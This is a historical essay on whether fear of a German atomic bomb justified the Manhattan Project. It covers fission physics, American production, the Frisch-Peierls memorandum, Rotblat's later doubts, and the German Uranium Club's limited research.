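# Deterring a German atomic bomb: the wartime justification for the Manhattan Project and its lapse

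## The atomic bomb projects of the Second World War

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1945. Scientists in several other countries also worked on atomic weapons during the Second World War, but none got close. French physicists did important early work until Germany occupied their country in June 1940. The British were ahead of the Americans for a time, but they were fighting for survival and could not spare the resources for a full programme, so they sent scientists to the American sites. Japan did little more than build several cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles). The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. German scientists studied uranium throughout the war but, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), were little nearer to a weapon at the end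 than at the beginning.

Many of the scientists who pressed for the American programme were refugees from Nazi and Fascist rule. They feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and some of them thought that only an Allied bomb could keep Hitler from using his. By late 1944 the Allies had strong evidence that there was no German bomb to fear. The work continued, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan. People still disagree about whether the project remained justified once its original reason no longer applied. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where some argue that they must build a dangerous technology because a rival will if they don't.

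### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium has 92 protons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has 143. Most of the difficulty of making a bomb comes from the scarcity of uranium-235.

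In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two radiochemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the products included barium, a much lighter element with 56 protons. The uranium nucleus had broken into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that the split released a great deal of energy. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy according to Einstein's formula E = mc². Frisch named the process fission.

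A nucleus that splits also releases about two neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus, and so on in a chain reaction. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly one, the reaction runs steadily and can supply power. If it is above one, the reaction grows. With *k* = 2, eighty doublings take it from a single nucleus to about 10²⁴, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

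In a bomb, the chain reaction also has to grow extremely fast. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 readily, but a chain reaction that depends on them might blow the metal apart before it had gone far, doing little other damage. A bomb therefore needs fission by fast neutrons. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but only if they have more energy than the reaction reliably supplies, so uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction. A bomb has to use concentrated uranium-235, or a similar material, and needs at least a critical mass of it, the smallest amount in which enough neutrons hit another nucleus before they escape through the surface.

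Well into 1941, nobody in Washington had a firm idea of how much uranium a bomb would need. An American scientific review in May 1941 discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons and gave 1945 as the earliest date for one. Minds changed after a draft of a British report reached the Americans in July. The British government had set up a group, code-named the MAUD Committee, in spring 1940 to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The committee concluded that uranium-235 would fission with fast neutrons, that ten kilograms would produce an enormous explosion, and that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which might be ready in about two years.

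### Two routes to a bomb

One route is to separate uranium-235 from natural uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them, and their masses differ by only about one percent. Every method has to exploit that small difference, and most have to repeat the process many times. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms. The lighter ones bend more and land in a separate collector. With the equipment of 1940, a single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules get through slightly more readily, so the gas that comes out is very slightly richer in uranium-235. It then goes on to the next barrier in a long cascade.

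The Americans built plants for both methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and added a third, for a process called thermal diffusion, when the first two ran into trouble. They came to use the plants in combination, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one into another. The gaseous diffusion plant was planned as 50 four-storey buildings in a U shape half a mile long. The electromagnetic plant's magnets would have needed so much copper that the Army instead borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the coils.

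The other route uses the common isotope, uranium-238. After absorbing a neutron, its nucleus can decay into plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg identified at Berkeley in February 1941. By May he had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, which at the time looked cheaper and simpler than separating isotopes.

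The neutrons come from a reactor, called a "pile" in the 1940s. This kind of reactor contains natural uranium and a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons and so makes the scarce uranium-235 more likely to capture them. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got the first one running on 2 December 1942. It contained 400 tons of graphite, six tons of uranium metal and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and initially produced half a watt. For the production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, engineers planned for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. The uranium came out dangerously radioactive, so operators extracted the plutonium by remote control from behind thick concrete, in buildings 800 feet long. The chemical company DuPont had to scale up the extraction process from Seaborg's laboratory work by a factor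 of around a billion.

Either material had to go from below the critical mass to above it almost instantly. Designers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. They could not purify plutonium well enough for a gun to work, so they surrounded it with explosives that squeezed it, a method known as implosion.

### Research and production

A research programme is work to find out whether a weapon is possible and how to make it. A production programme is the industrial work of making it, including the necessary plants, materials and labour. The two overlap in time, and production may depend on good research, but a country can do research for years without starting production.

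On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, briefed President Franklin Roosevelt on the British findings. Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible and find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without a further presidential order. Spending had been small until then. The government first funded uranium work in February 1940, with $6,000. Even after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the electromagnetic project at Berkeley received only $400,000.

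The move to production took most of 1942. In May the scientists in charge recommended full production planning for every method under study, because they could not tell which would work. The Army took over construction in the summer, and in September it gave command to Colonel Leslie Groves (soon a general), who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, based on a report from Bush that itemised $500 million of spending. Gosling warns against treating this approval as the moment of decision, since it followed from commitments Roosevelt had made by January 1942. Still, Bush had needed the order since October 1941.

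Work on the production plants began before the research was done. Groves told DuPont to start design and construction on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's reactor first ran. DuPont judged that producing plutonium in quantity by 1945 was possible but unlikely. To save time, the project went straight to full-scale plants where industry would normally have built a pilot plant first, and this later caused delays. The magnet coils in the first section of the electromagnetic plant shorted out, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

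The difference between research and an industrial programme matters for judging the German threat. In 1941 the Allies knew that fission had been discovered in a Berlin laboratory and that, since spring 1940, Germany had given over a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute there to uranium work, but both facts concerned research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, German research continued after 1942 but never grew into an industrial programme like the American one.

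The main dates, as Gosling gives them, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to Roosevelt about the possibility of uranium bombs and about German research; Roosevelt hears the contents in October |
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee's draft report reaches the Americans |
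| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test, in New Mexico: the first atomic explosion, with a plutonium device |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

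Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, so the Allies never had an atomic bomb to threaten it with while it was fighting.

### Size and cost

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, which draws on the Army's personnel report. Because turnover was high, especially among construction workers, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war. This total is less certain than the peak figure because it depends on an assumed rate of turnover. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand workers at most.

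The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge took $1.19 billion and Hanford $390 million, together more than four-fifths of the total. Los Alamos took $74 million, and "research and development" another $70 million. The early estimates were far too low. In November 1941 an American scientific committee had estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the three separation plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1 billion.

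Gosling's total of $2.2 billion "by the end of the war" is slightly too high. The official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, has a monthly table of spending, which a reader, Stan Norris, copied out beneath Wellerstein's article. The table gives a total of about $1.9 billion by December 1945 and $2.19 billion by December 1946. Spending was highest in 1944, at $939 million, and had reached a total of $1.3 billion by the end of that year.

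In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took up about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product and 1 percent of federal spending, according to Stine's comparison for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Apollo moon programme peaked at the same share of GDP and at 2.2 percent of federal spending. Stine and Brookings both took their costs from Hewlett and Anderson, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

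### What deterrence means

Deterrence is preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit them. It does not require being able to stop the act. Even if nothing could reliably keep a German atomic bomb from reaching London, Britain might still hope that Hitler would hold back if he expected to lose Berlin in return. Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, made this case to the British government in a 1940 memorandum. The claim that the Allies had to build a bomb for this purpose is the deterrence rationale.

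Roughly, the threat should work when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what the actor would gain from the attack, *C* is what it would lose in the reply, and *p* is its own estimate of the chance of a reply. The threat therefore has no effect until the actor knows of it and believes it.

Defence blocks or weakens the attack itself. In 1945, when American officials discussed demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it on a city, one of their objections was that the Japanese might shoot down the plane. Shooting it down would have stopped the bomb whatever either side believed about the other's intentions.

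The Allies also tried preventive action, which means destroying a rival's project before it produces a weapon. Joachim Rønneberg took part in a raid that blew up the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, which supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes a newspaper's judgement that the raid slowed the German effort but did not end it.

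A state may also build a weapon in order to use it first. The bomb can be identical to one meant for deterrence, and a government can change its plan without changing the weapon. The clearest example comes from the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials under Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that on 31 May 1945, weeks after Germany's surrender, the committee agreed that the United States should drop the bomb on Japan without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Japan had no atomic bomb, so there was no atomic attack to deter. The committee wanted the shock to bring about a surrender, and it advised keeping the weapon secret until the bombing.

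## The argument for building a bomb to deter a German one

The deterrence rationale first reached a government in March 1940, in a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) describes how the two men, both at the University of Birmingham, came to write it. In autumn 1939 Peierls had published a formula for critical mass without putting numbers into it. Around February 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, and they calculated that about 600 grams would be enough for an explosion. They were alarmed that German scientists might be thinking along the same lines. Their department head, Marcus Oliphant, forwarded the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene what became the MAUD Committee. Frisch and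 Peierls could advise the committee but, as refugees, could not join it.

### The memorandum of March 1940

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) has a technical part and a shorter part for officials. In the shorter part, Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, and then listed five conclusions about the bomb.

They wrote that no material or structure could resist the bomb's explosion. They expected wind to spread the radioactive products, so Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and this might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. They considered setting it off underwater near a naval base, but thought that flooding and radiation would kill many civilians there too.

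They had no information about Germany, but all the theoretical data were in print, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They thought this would be hard to find out, because a separation plant could be small enough to escape attention. They suggested watching the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best way of separating isotopes. They also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realised that separated uranium would make a bomb. They therefore wanted strict secrecy, since even a rumour might lead a German scientist to the idea.

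Frisch and Peierls made the case for deterrence in their fourth conclusion. If Germany had the bomb or was going to have it, they argued, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so Britain would be too late if it waited for proof of a German bomb. They therefore wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if the government did not intend to attack anyone with the bomb.

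Last, they proposed squads in lead-plated cars and aircraft to measure radiation after an explosion and keep people out of the danger zone.

When Frisch and Peierls asked for production in March 1940, research had barely begun and nobody had separated enough uranium-235 to test their claims. As a fallback, they urged the government to take immediate steps to obtain at least a small separated sample, which they wrote would settle the one real uncertainty, the critical size.

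### Einstein's letter and Rotblat's reasoning

In an older and better-known warning, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction in uranium looked almost certain in the near future and that extremely powerful bombs might follow, though this was much less certain. He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, but that a boat could carry one into a port and destroy the port. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, most likely wrote the text, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

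The last paragraph of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt gives two facts about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and the son of Ernst von Weizsäcker, a senior German official, was attached to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein asked for a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and money to speed up experiments. He did not mention retaliation or ask Roosevelt to build a bomb. A reader could agree with the whole letter and still conclude that the United States should only monitor German research.

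Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939, had a theory of deterrence, by his own later account. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that the idea of an atomic bomb occurred to him in February 1939, while he was still in Poland. He tried to put it out of his mind because he thought scientists had no business making such weapons, but he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. That summer he showed his calculations to his former supervisor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to his account of the visit, extracted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Wertenstein found no scientific error and would not advise him on the moral question, though he said he would never do such work himself. The war began two days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool. Poland fell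 within weeks, and by the end of the year he was doing experiments to find out whether a bomb was feasible.

Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled justifying his work on the bomb to himself by reasoning that only an Allied bomb and a threat to retaliate could stop Germany from using its own. He "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans". He published this 46 years after the events, when the Cold War had made the theory of deterrence familiar, and he pointed out the resemblance himself. He may have remembered his reasoning as tidier than it was. But he gave the same motive in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), where he called fear of the Germans the only reason he had worked on the bomb.

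### The argument in premises

Put together, the reasoning of Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat comes to this:

1. The Allies can build an atomic bomb in time.
2. Germany may build one.
3. There is no defence against an atomic bomb.
4. The threat of a reply in kind would restrain Hitler.
5. No lesser measure would protect the Allies.

Therefore the Allies should build an atomic bomb, even if they never intend to attack with it.

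The conclusion depends on all five. For example, there is nothing to deter if Germany has no prospect of a bomb, and an Allied bomb offers no protection if Hitler would ignore the threat.

### Building a bomb in time

Frisch and Peierls were optimistic about the first premise partly because of a mistake. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, a later reprint, includes the calculation. They assumed that a fast neutron travels an average of 2.6 cm through uranium metal before it hits a nucleus. By Peierls's formula, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. At the density they used, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a ball of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

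The 2.6 cm came from a theoretical estimate of how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which nobody had measured. A note added to the reprint in March 1994 gives the true value as about a third of that estimate. A neutron therefore travels about three times as far, which makes the critical radius three times as large and the mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, about thirty times as large. Reed gives the modern figure for the mass as about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times what they calculated. He still judged their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024).

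The mistake made a bomb look much closer than it was. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant of 100,000 separating tubes that produced 100 grams a day. It could make 600 grams in six days but would need 460 days to make 46 kilograms. The mistake also made a German bomb look closer and supported their claim that a German plant might escape notice. The plants at Oak Ridge turned out to be far larger than the one they had imagined.

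But the case for building a bomb did not depend on the mistake. Frisch and Peierls had put the critical size at about one pound of uranium-235. The MAUD Committee (1941) assumed about 25 pounds for each bomb and still recommended giving the work the highest priority. It estimated that a plant costing £5 million could supply three bombs a month.

The committee expected a bomb in about two years. It took four, and by then Germany had surrendered. The Allies still had a bomb first, since Germany never built one. But if Germany had produced a bomb in early 1944, London would have gone more than a year without a deterrent to protect it.

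### The chance of a German bomb

The evidence for the second premise in 1939 and 1940 was thin but reasonable. Germans had discovered fission, the relevant physics was in print, and Germany controlled uranium mines and had stopped selling the ore. Peierls had grown up in Berlin and earned his doctorate under Werner Heisenberg, so he knew how good the German physicists were. By 1941 the MAUD Committee had added that Germany had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water. It also thought its own line of work would probably occur to any capable physicist.

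That last point is an inference from ability, which is limited evidence. A capable physicist might have the idea but overestimate the critical mass. The German government might decide that the bomb would come too late for the war, or give the labour and materials to something else. Frisch and Peierls accepted that perhaps no German had had the idea.

Still, the premise is only that Germany *may* build a bomb. For someone who expected a plant to cost £5 million, even a one in ten chance of losing the centre of London would have been ample reason to start. The weakness of this reasoning is that it can continue indefinitely, because as long as nobody knows what Germany is doing, nobody can put the chance at zero. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, was still warning that the Germans might be ahead. The premise is a useful guide only if people revise their estimate of the chance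 when evidence arrives. Some evidence came from the American project itself. When Rotblat got to Los Alamos in early 1944 and saw how much effort the bomb took, even for a country whose industry the war had left untouched, he began to doubt that Germany could build one.

### Defence

Frisch and Peierls supported the third premise mainly by arguing that shelters would be inadequate. In the technical part of their memorandum, they conceded that deep cellars or tunnels might be fairly safe from radiation if air could be supplied from outside the contaminated area, but they saw no way to protect a city's population like this. They did not discuss shooting down the bomber.

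Air defence in the Second World War worked by attrition. If a defender shot down one bomber in ten on every raid, the attacker would soon run out of aircraft and crews, even though nine-tenths of the bombs had fallen. The same success rate would be useless against atomic bombs. The premise that air defences could not keep such a bomb from its target was nearly true in the autumn of 1940, when German aircraft were reaching London almost every night.

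By 1944 the argument for building a bomb as a deterrent was weaker. The German air force had few bombers left that could reach London, and those that tried suffered heavy losses. Airminded's *The next next war* (2007) quotes the British politician Robert Vansittart as saying that the only answer to the V-2 rocket had been to conquer the launch sites. But the V-2 carried about one ton of explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb weighed over four tons. The MAUD Committee had expected the gun inside a uranium bomb to weigh no more than a ton, but to fit the whole weapon into a rocket, a German designer would have had to make a lighter bomb than the Americans did. Delivery by boat, which Einstein had suggested, would have been simpler. These obstacles were not a reliable defence, since a single success would have been enough, but by the end of the war Germany would have had serious trouble delivering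 a bomb at all.

### Hitler and the counter-threat

Rotblat came to believe that the threat of retaliation would not have restrained Hitler. He wrote of "the folly of the deterrent thesis" in his 1985 essay, in a passage reprinted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*. If Hitler had had a bomb, Rotblat thought, his last order from the Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany, and he would have seen it as a heroic way to die. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, reports that Rotblat concluded his reasons for working on the bomb had been invalid. Rotblat then proposed to his colleagues in Liverpool a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons.

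In the formula *p* × *C* > *G*, Rotblat's objection concerns *C*, the attacker's loss from the reply. The threat to destroy German cities works only on someone who minds losing them, and there is good evidence that by the end of the war Hitler did not. On 19 March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own transport, industry and supplies so that the Allies could not use them.

The objection is strongest for the last months of the war. In 1941 or 1942 Hitler expected to win and to rule what he had conquered, so he had a great deal to lose. A threat that deterred him for three years and failed in the fourth would still have had some value. But a government has the most reason to use a new weapon when it is losing, so deterrence would have been least reliable when Germany most wanted to attack.

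A better reply is that Hitler would have needed other people to pass on the order to drop a bomb and carry it out, and many of them hoped to survive the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked with local officials and army commanders to obstruct the demolition order of March 1945, and much of the demolition never happened. Speer had a strong motive to exaggerate his part when he was on trial for his life at Nuremberg, but the bridges and factories that remained standing are evidence that people disobeyed. However, wrecking a country's industry takes thousands of people, any of whom can stall, while an atomic attack might need only one willing crew and a few officers, whom Hitler could have chosen for their loyalty.

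Nerve gas offers another comparison. In 1942 Germany began producing tabun, a nerve agent far more lethal than the gases of the First World War. It made about 12,000 tons but never used any in battle. The Allies had no nerve gas, but they had large stocks of older gases, and Churchill and Roosevelt had both publicly promised to reply in kind to a gas attack. On one reading, the threat of retaliation deterred even Hitler, as Frisch and Peierls hoped an Allied bomb would.

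Historians dispute why Germany did not use its nerve gas. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw its production, told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. This was false, but believing it could still have deterred Hitler. Speer testified that military men thought gas warfare insane because Allied aircraft could retaliate against unprotected German cities. Both accounts support deterrence, but there are other possible explanations. The German army was short of protective equipment and relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. By the time Germany had large stocks of nerve gas, it was losing the aircraft to deliver them. Some writers also point to Hitler's own injury by gas in 1918. Several of these factors probably mattered, and nobody can now separate their effects. The case is also not a close match for an atomic bomb, because a general could believe that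 nerve gas would gain Germany little, whereas a weapon that destroyed London in a day might have seemed worth the retaliation.

Germany also fired V-weapons at London from June 1944, while Allied bombers were destroying German cities. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the Allies were already bombing as hard as they could and had little further punishment to threaten without an atomic bomb.

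Deterrence also required Germany to know about the threat and believe it. Rotblat, writing late in life in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that leaders who rely on deterrence must convince an enemy that they would use the weapon, or the enemy will call their bluff. His 1939 plan was for a bomb that nobody would use. Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could decently use one, yet they recommended threatening to do so. After the British burned Hamburg in 1943, such a threat would have been believable, because German leaders had little reason to think that the Allies would spare a city to protect its civilians.

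Secrecy was harder to reconcile with deterrence. Frisch and Peierls wanted Germany to hear nothing, so that no German would get the idea. That made sense while there was no bomb, but to deter Germany the Allies would eventually have had to reveal theirs, and Frisch and Peierls did not say when or how. An early announcement might have driven the Germans to work harder, and a late one might have come after a German attack.

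On balance, the fourth premise is the weakest of the five as a prediction about Hitler. It is more plausible as a claim that the threat would make an atomic attack less likely. Someone who thought the threat had only a modest chance of stopping an attack might still prefer that to no chance.

### Lesser measures

Frisch and Peierls themselves suggested several cheaper precautions, mainly secrecy and a watch on German uranium. Denying Germany the ore was another possibility. The largest supplies were in Canada and the Belgian Congo, but Germany already had the Czech mines, so a blockade could not cut off its supply completely.

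The Allies put the most effort into cutting off Germany's heavy water. The Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork was the only large source in Europe. In November 1942 the British sent two gliders of engineers to destroy it. Both crashed, and the Germans shot the survivors. In February 1943 Rønneberg led a small party of Norwegians trained in Britain into the plant at night. They blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water and escaped without firing a shot. The Germans repaired the cells and resumed production within months. American bombers attacked in November 1943. They killed more than twenty civilians and missed the cells, which were in a basement, but the Germans gave up production there and decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people.

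These raids cost a tiny fraction of what the Manhattan Project did, and they reduced Hitler's supplies regardless of what he was willing to sacrifice. In that respect sabotage was a better answer than deterrence. But the repairs after February 1943 showed that a successful raid might delay the Germans by only a few months. Heavy water also helped only with the plutonium route, so its loss would not have held up a plant that separated uranium-235. For this reason the MAUD Committee had thought in 1941, before the importance of plutonium was clear, that heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate value in the war. Saboteurs also have to know about a plant to attack it, and the fear in 1940 was of an undiscovered separation plant.

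Conventional warfare eventually removed the danger by defeating Germany, but nobody could rely on that in 1940. France fell three months after the memorandum, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was yet in the war. The fifth premise was therefore reasonable when Frisch and Peierls wrote, and it became less so as the Allied armies advanced on Germany.

### Deterring Germany and defeating it

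Fear of a German bomb can also support a different plan, to get the bomb first and win the war with it. The MAUD Committee, which owed its existence to the memorandum, was already thinking this way in 1941, when it concluded that a uranium bomb was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It praised the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in air effort compared with ordinary bombing. Its general statement and conclusions did not mention a counter-threat. The committee also gave a third reason, which did not depend on Germany: the work would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

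American scientists wrote in similar terms. Compton led the National Academy of Sciences committee that advised the government on uranium, and in May 1941 his *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended an intensified effort with national defence in view. In November the committee reported that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). This can be read both as a warning about Germany and as a recommendation for the United States.

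The scientists often failed to distinguish building a bomb to deter Germany from building one to use first. In his National Security Archive interview, Rotblat said that Hitler could win the war if he had the bomb, and a little later that the Allies needed one so that nobody would use it. But the fear that Hitler would win gives just as much reason to bomb him before he is ready as to deter him. Peierls told Cathcart (1995), in *One Man and His Bomb*, that his main motive had been fear that the Germans "would get there first", and that the thought of the weapon "exclusively in Hitler's hands was a nightmare". A British bomb would remove the danger of a German monopoly even if it came second, whereas the winner of a race would have a monopoly of its own and would have to decide what to do with it.

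While a German bomb still seemed possible, it made little practical difference whether the Manhattan Project aimed to deter Germany or to win the war with the bomb, because both aims required the same plants and the same haste. Someone who wanted only to deter Germany could stop on learning that it had no bomb and no prospect of one, but that news, though welcome, would not have stopped someone who wanted to use the bomb to win the war.

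## What Germany did with its uranium research

Official German work on uranium began in April 1939, three months before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020) describes two separate starts. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the education ministry about the possibilities of nuclear energy. Abraham Esau, who headed physics at the ministry's Reich Research Council, then held a conference in Berlin, where participants recommended that Germany secure its uranium and ban exports. The same week, Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. Their letter reached Kurt Diebner, an expert on explosives and nuclear physics at Army Ordnance, which developed the army's weapons.

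### The Uranium Club

Within days of the outbreak of war, the army told Esau to stop and took his uranium. On 16 September 1939 Diebner and his superior, Erich Schumann, met some of the country's leading nuclear physicists, including Otto Hahn. The resulting research projects became known as the Uranium Club (Uranverein). Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at Leipzig, took on the theory of chain reactions, and Harteck worked on separating isotopes. The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker (2024) considers Harteck and Heisenberg the most important scientists in the work and Diebner its most important administrator.

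The Uranium Club included separate groups in Leipzig, Berlin, Hamburg, Heidelberg and at the army's Gottow site. They ran their own experiments but needed the same scarce uranium and heavy water.

Heisenberg finished a two-part report on energy from fission in February 1940, which, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, established him as the leading German expert. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that only half a page of the 42-page report describes a nuclear explosive, and they read that description as a vague account of an exploding reactor. Nobody in the Uranium Club wrote anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

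The Germans knew in principle about both routes to a bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son Einstein had mentioned, thought of making an explosive from element 93, which forms in a reactor. He and his colleagues learned from an American article in June 1940 that element 93 soon decays into the much longer-lived element 94, later called plutonium. But they did no experiments on plutonium. Before anyone had a working reactor, only a cyclotron could make enough of it to study, and none of the 14 cyclotrons running in the world in 1939 was in Germany.

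Harteck and Groth tried to separate uranium-235 with Clusius's method, the one that had worried Frisch and Peierls. It worked badly with uranium hexafluoride, the only practical uranium gas, and they gave it up in autumn 1941. They turned to centrifuges, which never got past the experimental stage.

### The decisions of 1942

By the end of 1941 the German army was stuck outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. On 5 December Schumann wrote to the directors of the uranium institutes that the army could justify the work only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". On 16 December the army decided to cut its funding and return the project to the Reich Research Council. According to *Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, the winter's review made clear that Germany could not build atomic bombs in time to influence the war.

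Army Ordnance wrote a long report for a conference in February 1942. Popp and colleagues note that its introduction and conclusion praise plutonium as an explosive, while the technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports, contain no work on it. The plan began with a self-sustaining reactor, which engineers could then develop into a practical machine for driving ships or supplying power. Explosives came last, and the report gave no firm view of their prospects. The army continued to fund Diebner's group at Gottow until spring 1943, when the research council took over the funding.

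In early June 1942 (accounts differ between the 4th and the 6th), Heisenberg and several colleagues met Speer, the armaments minister, and senior officers. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, asked how large a bomb it would take to destroy a city like London. Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple (Gottstein, 2016, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*). Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and is sympathetic to him. Heisenberg also told the meeting that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. He recalled in his memoirs that the physicists asked for so little money that he suggested one or two million marks instead, and that they apparently could not use more.

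Germany's uranium research programme ran for nearly three years after the physicists reported to Speer, and Germany had no production programme to abandon. A common account is therefore misleading when it says that the physicists told Speer a bomb would take at least three to five years and that Germany then abandoned the project. The introduction to GHDI's *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, part of an online collection of historical documents, gives this account.

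There is little evidence for the common claim that Hitler himself decided against a bomb in June 1942. Walker traces the crucial judgement to the army's review, months before the meeting with Speer. Speer wrote that he told Hitler about the meeting only briefly, on 23 June, and that fission came up just once in some 2,200 recorded points from their conferences. By his own account, Speer himself gave up on a bomb that autumn, after asking the physicists again how long it would take. His memoirs are unreliable in places, but nobody seems to have asked Hitler for a production programme that he could have refused.

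### The reactor experiments

To test a reactor design, the physicists put a neutron source at the centre of some uranium and moderator and counted the neutrons that reached the surface. If more came out than the source supplied, fission was multiplying them. A larger version would lose a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so it might then sustain a chain reaction without the source.

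Heisenberg and Robert Döpel got the first increase in neutrons at Leipzig in May 1942, using uranium powder and 140 kilograms of heavy water. *An Early History of Heavy Water* puts it at 13 percent. They predicted that about ten tons of uranium metal and five tons of heavy water would sustain a chain reaction. On 23 June, the day Speer reported to Hitler, hydrogen from the surrounding water exploded and destroyed the apparatus. Fermi's group in Chicago got its first comparable result at about the same time, and had a working reactor by December.

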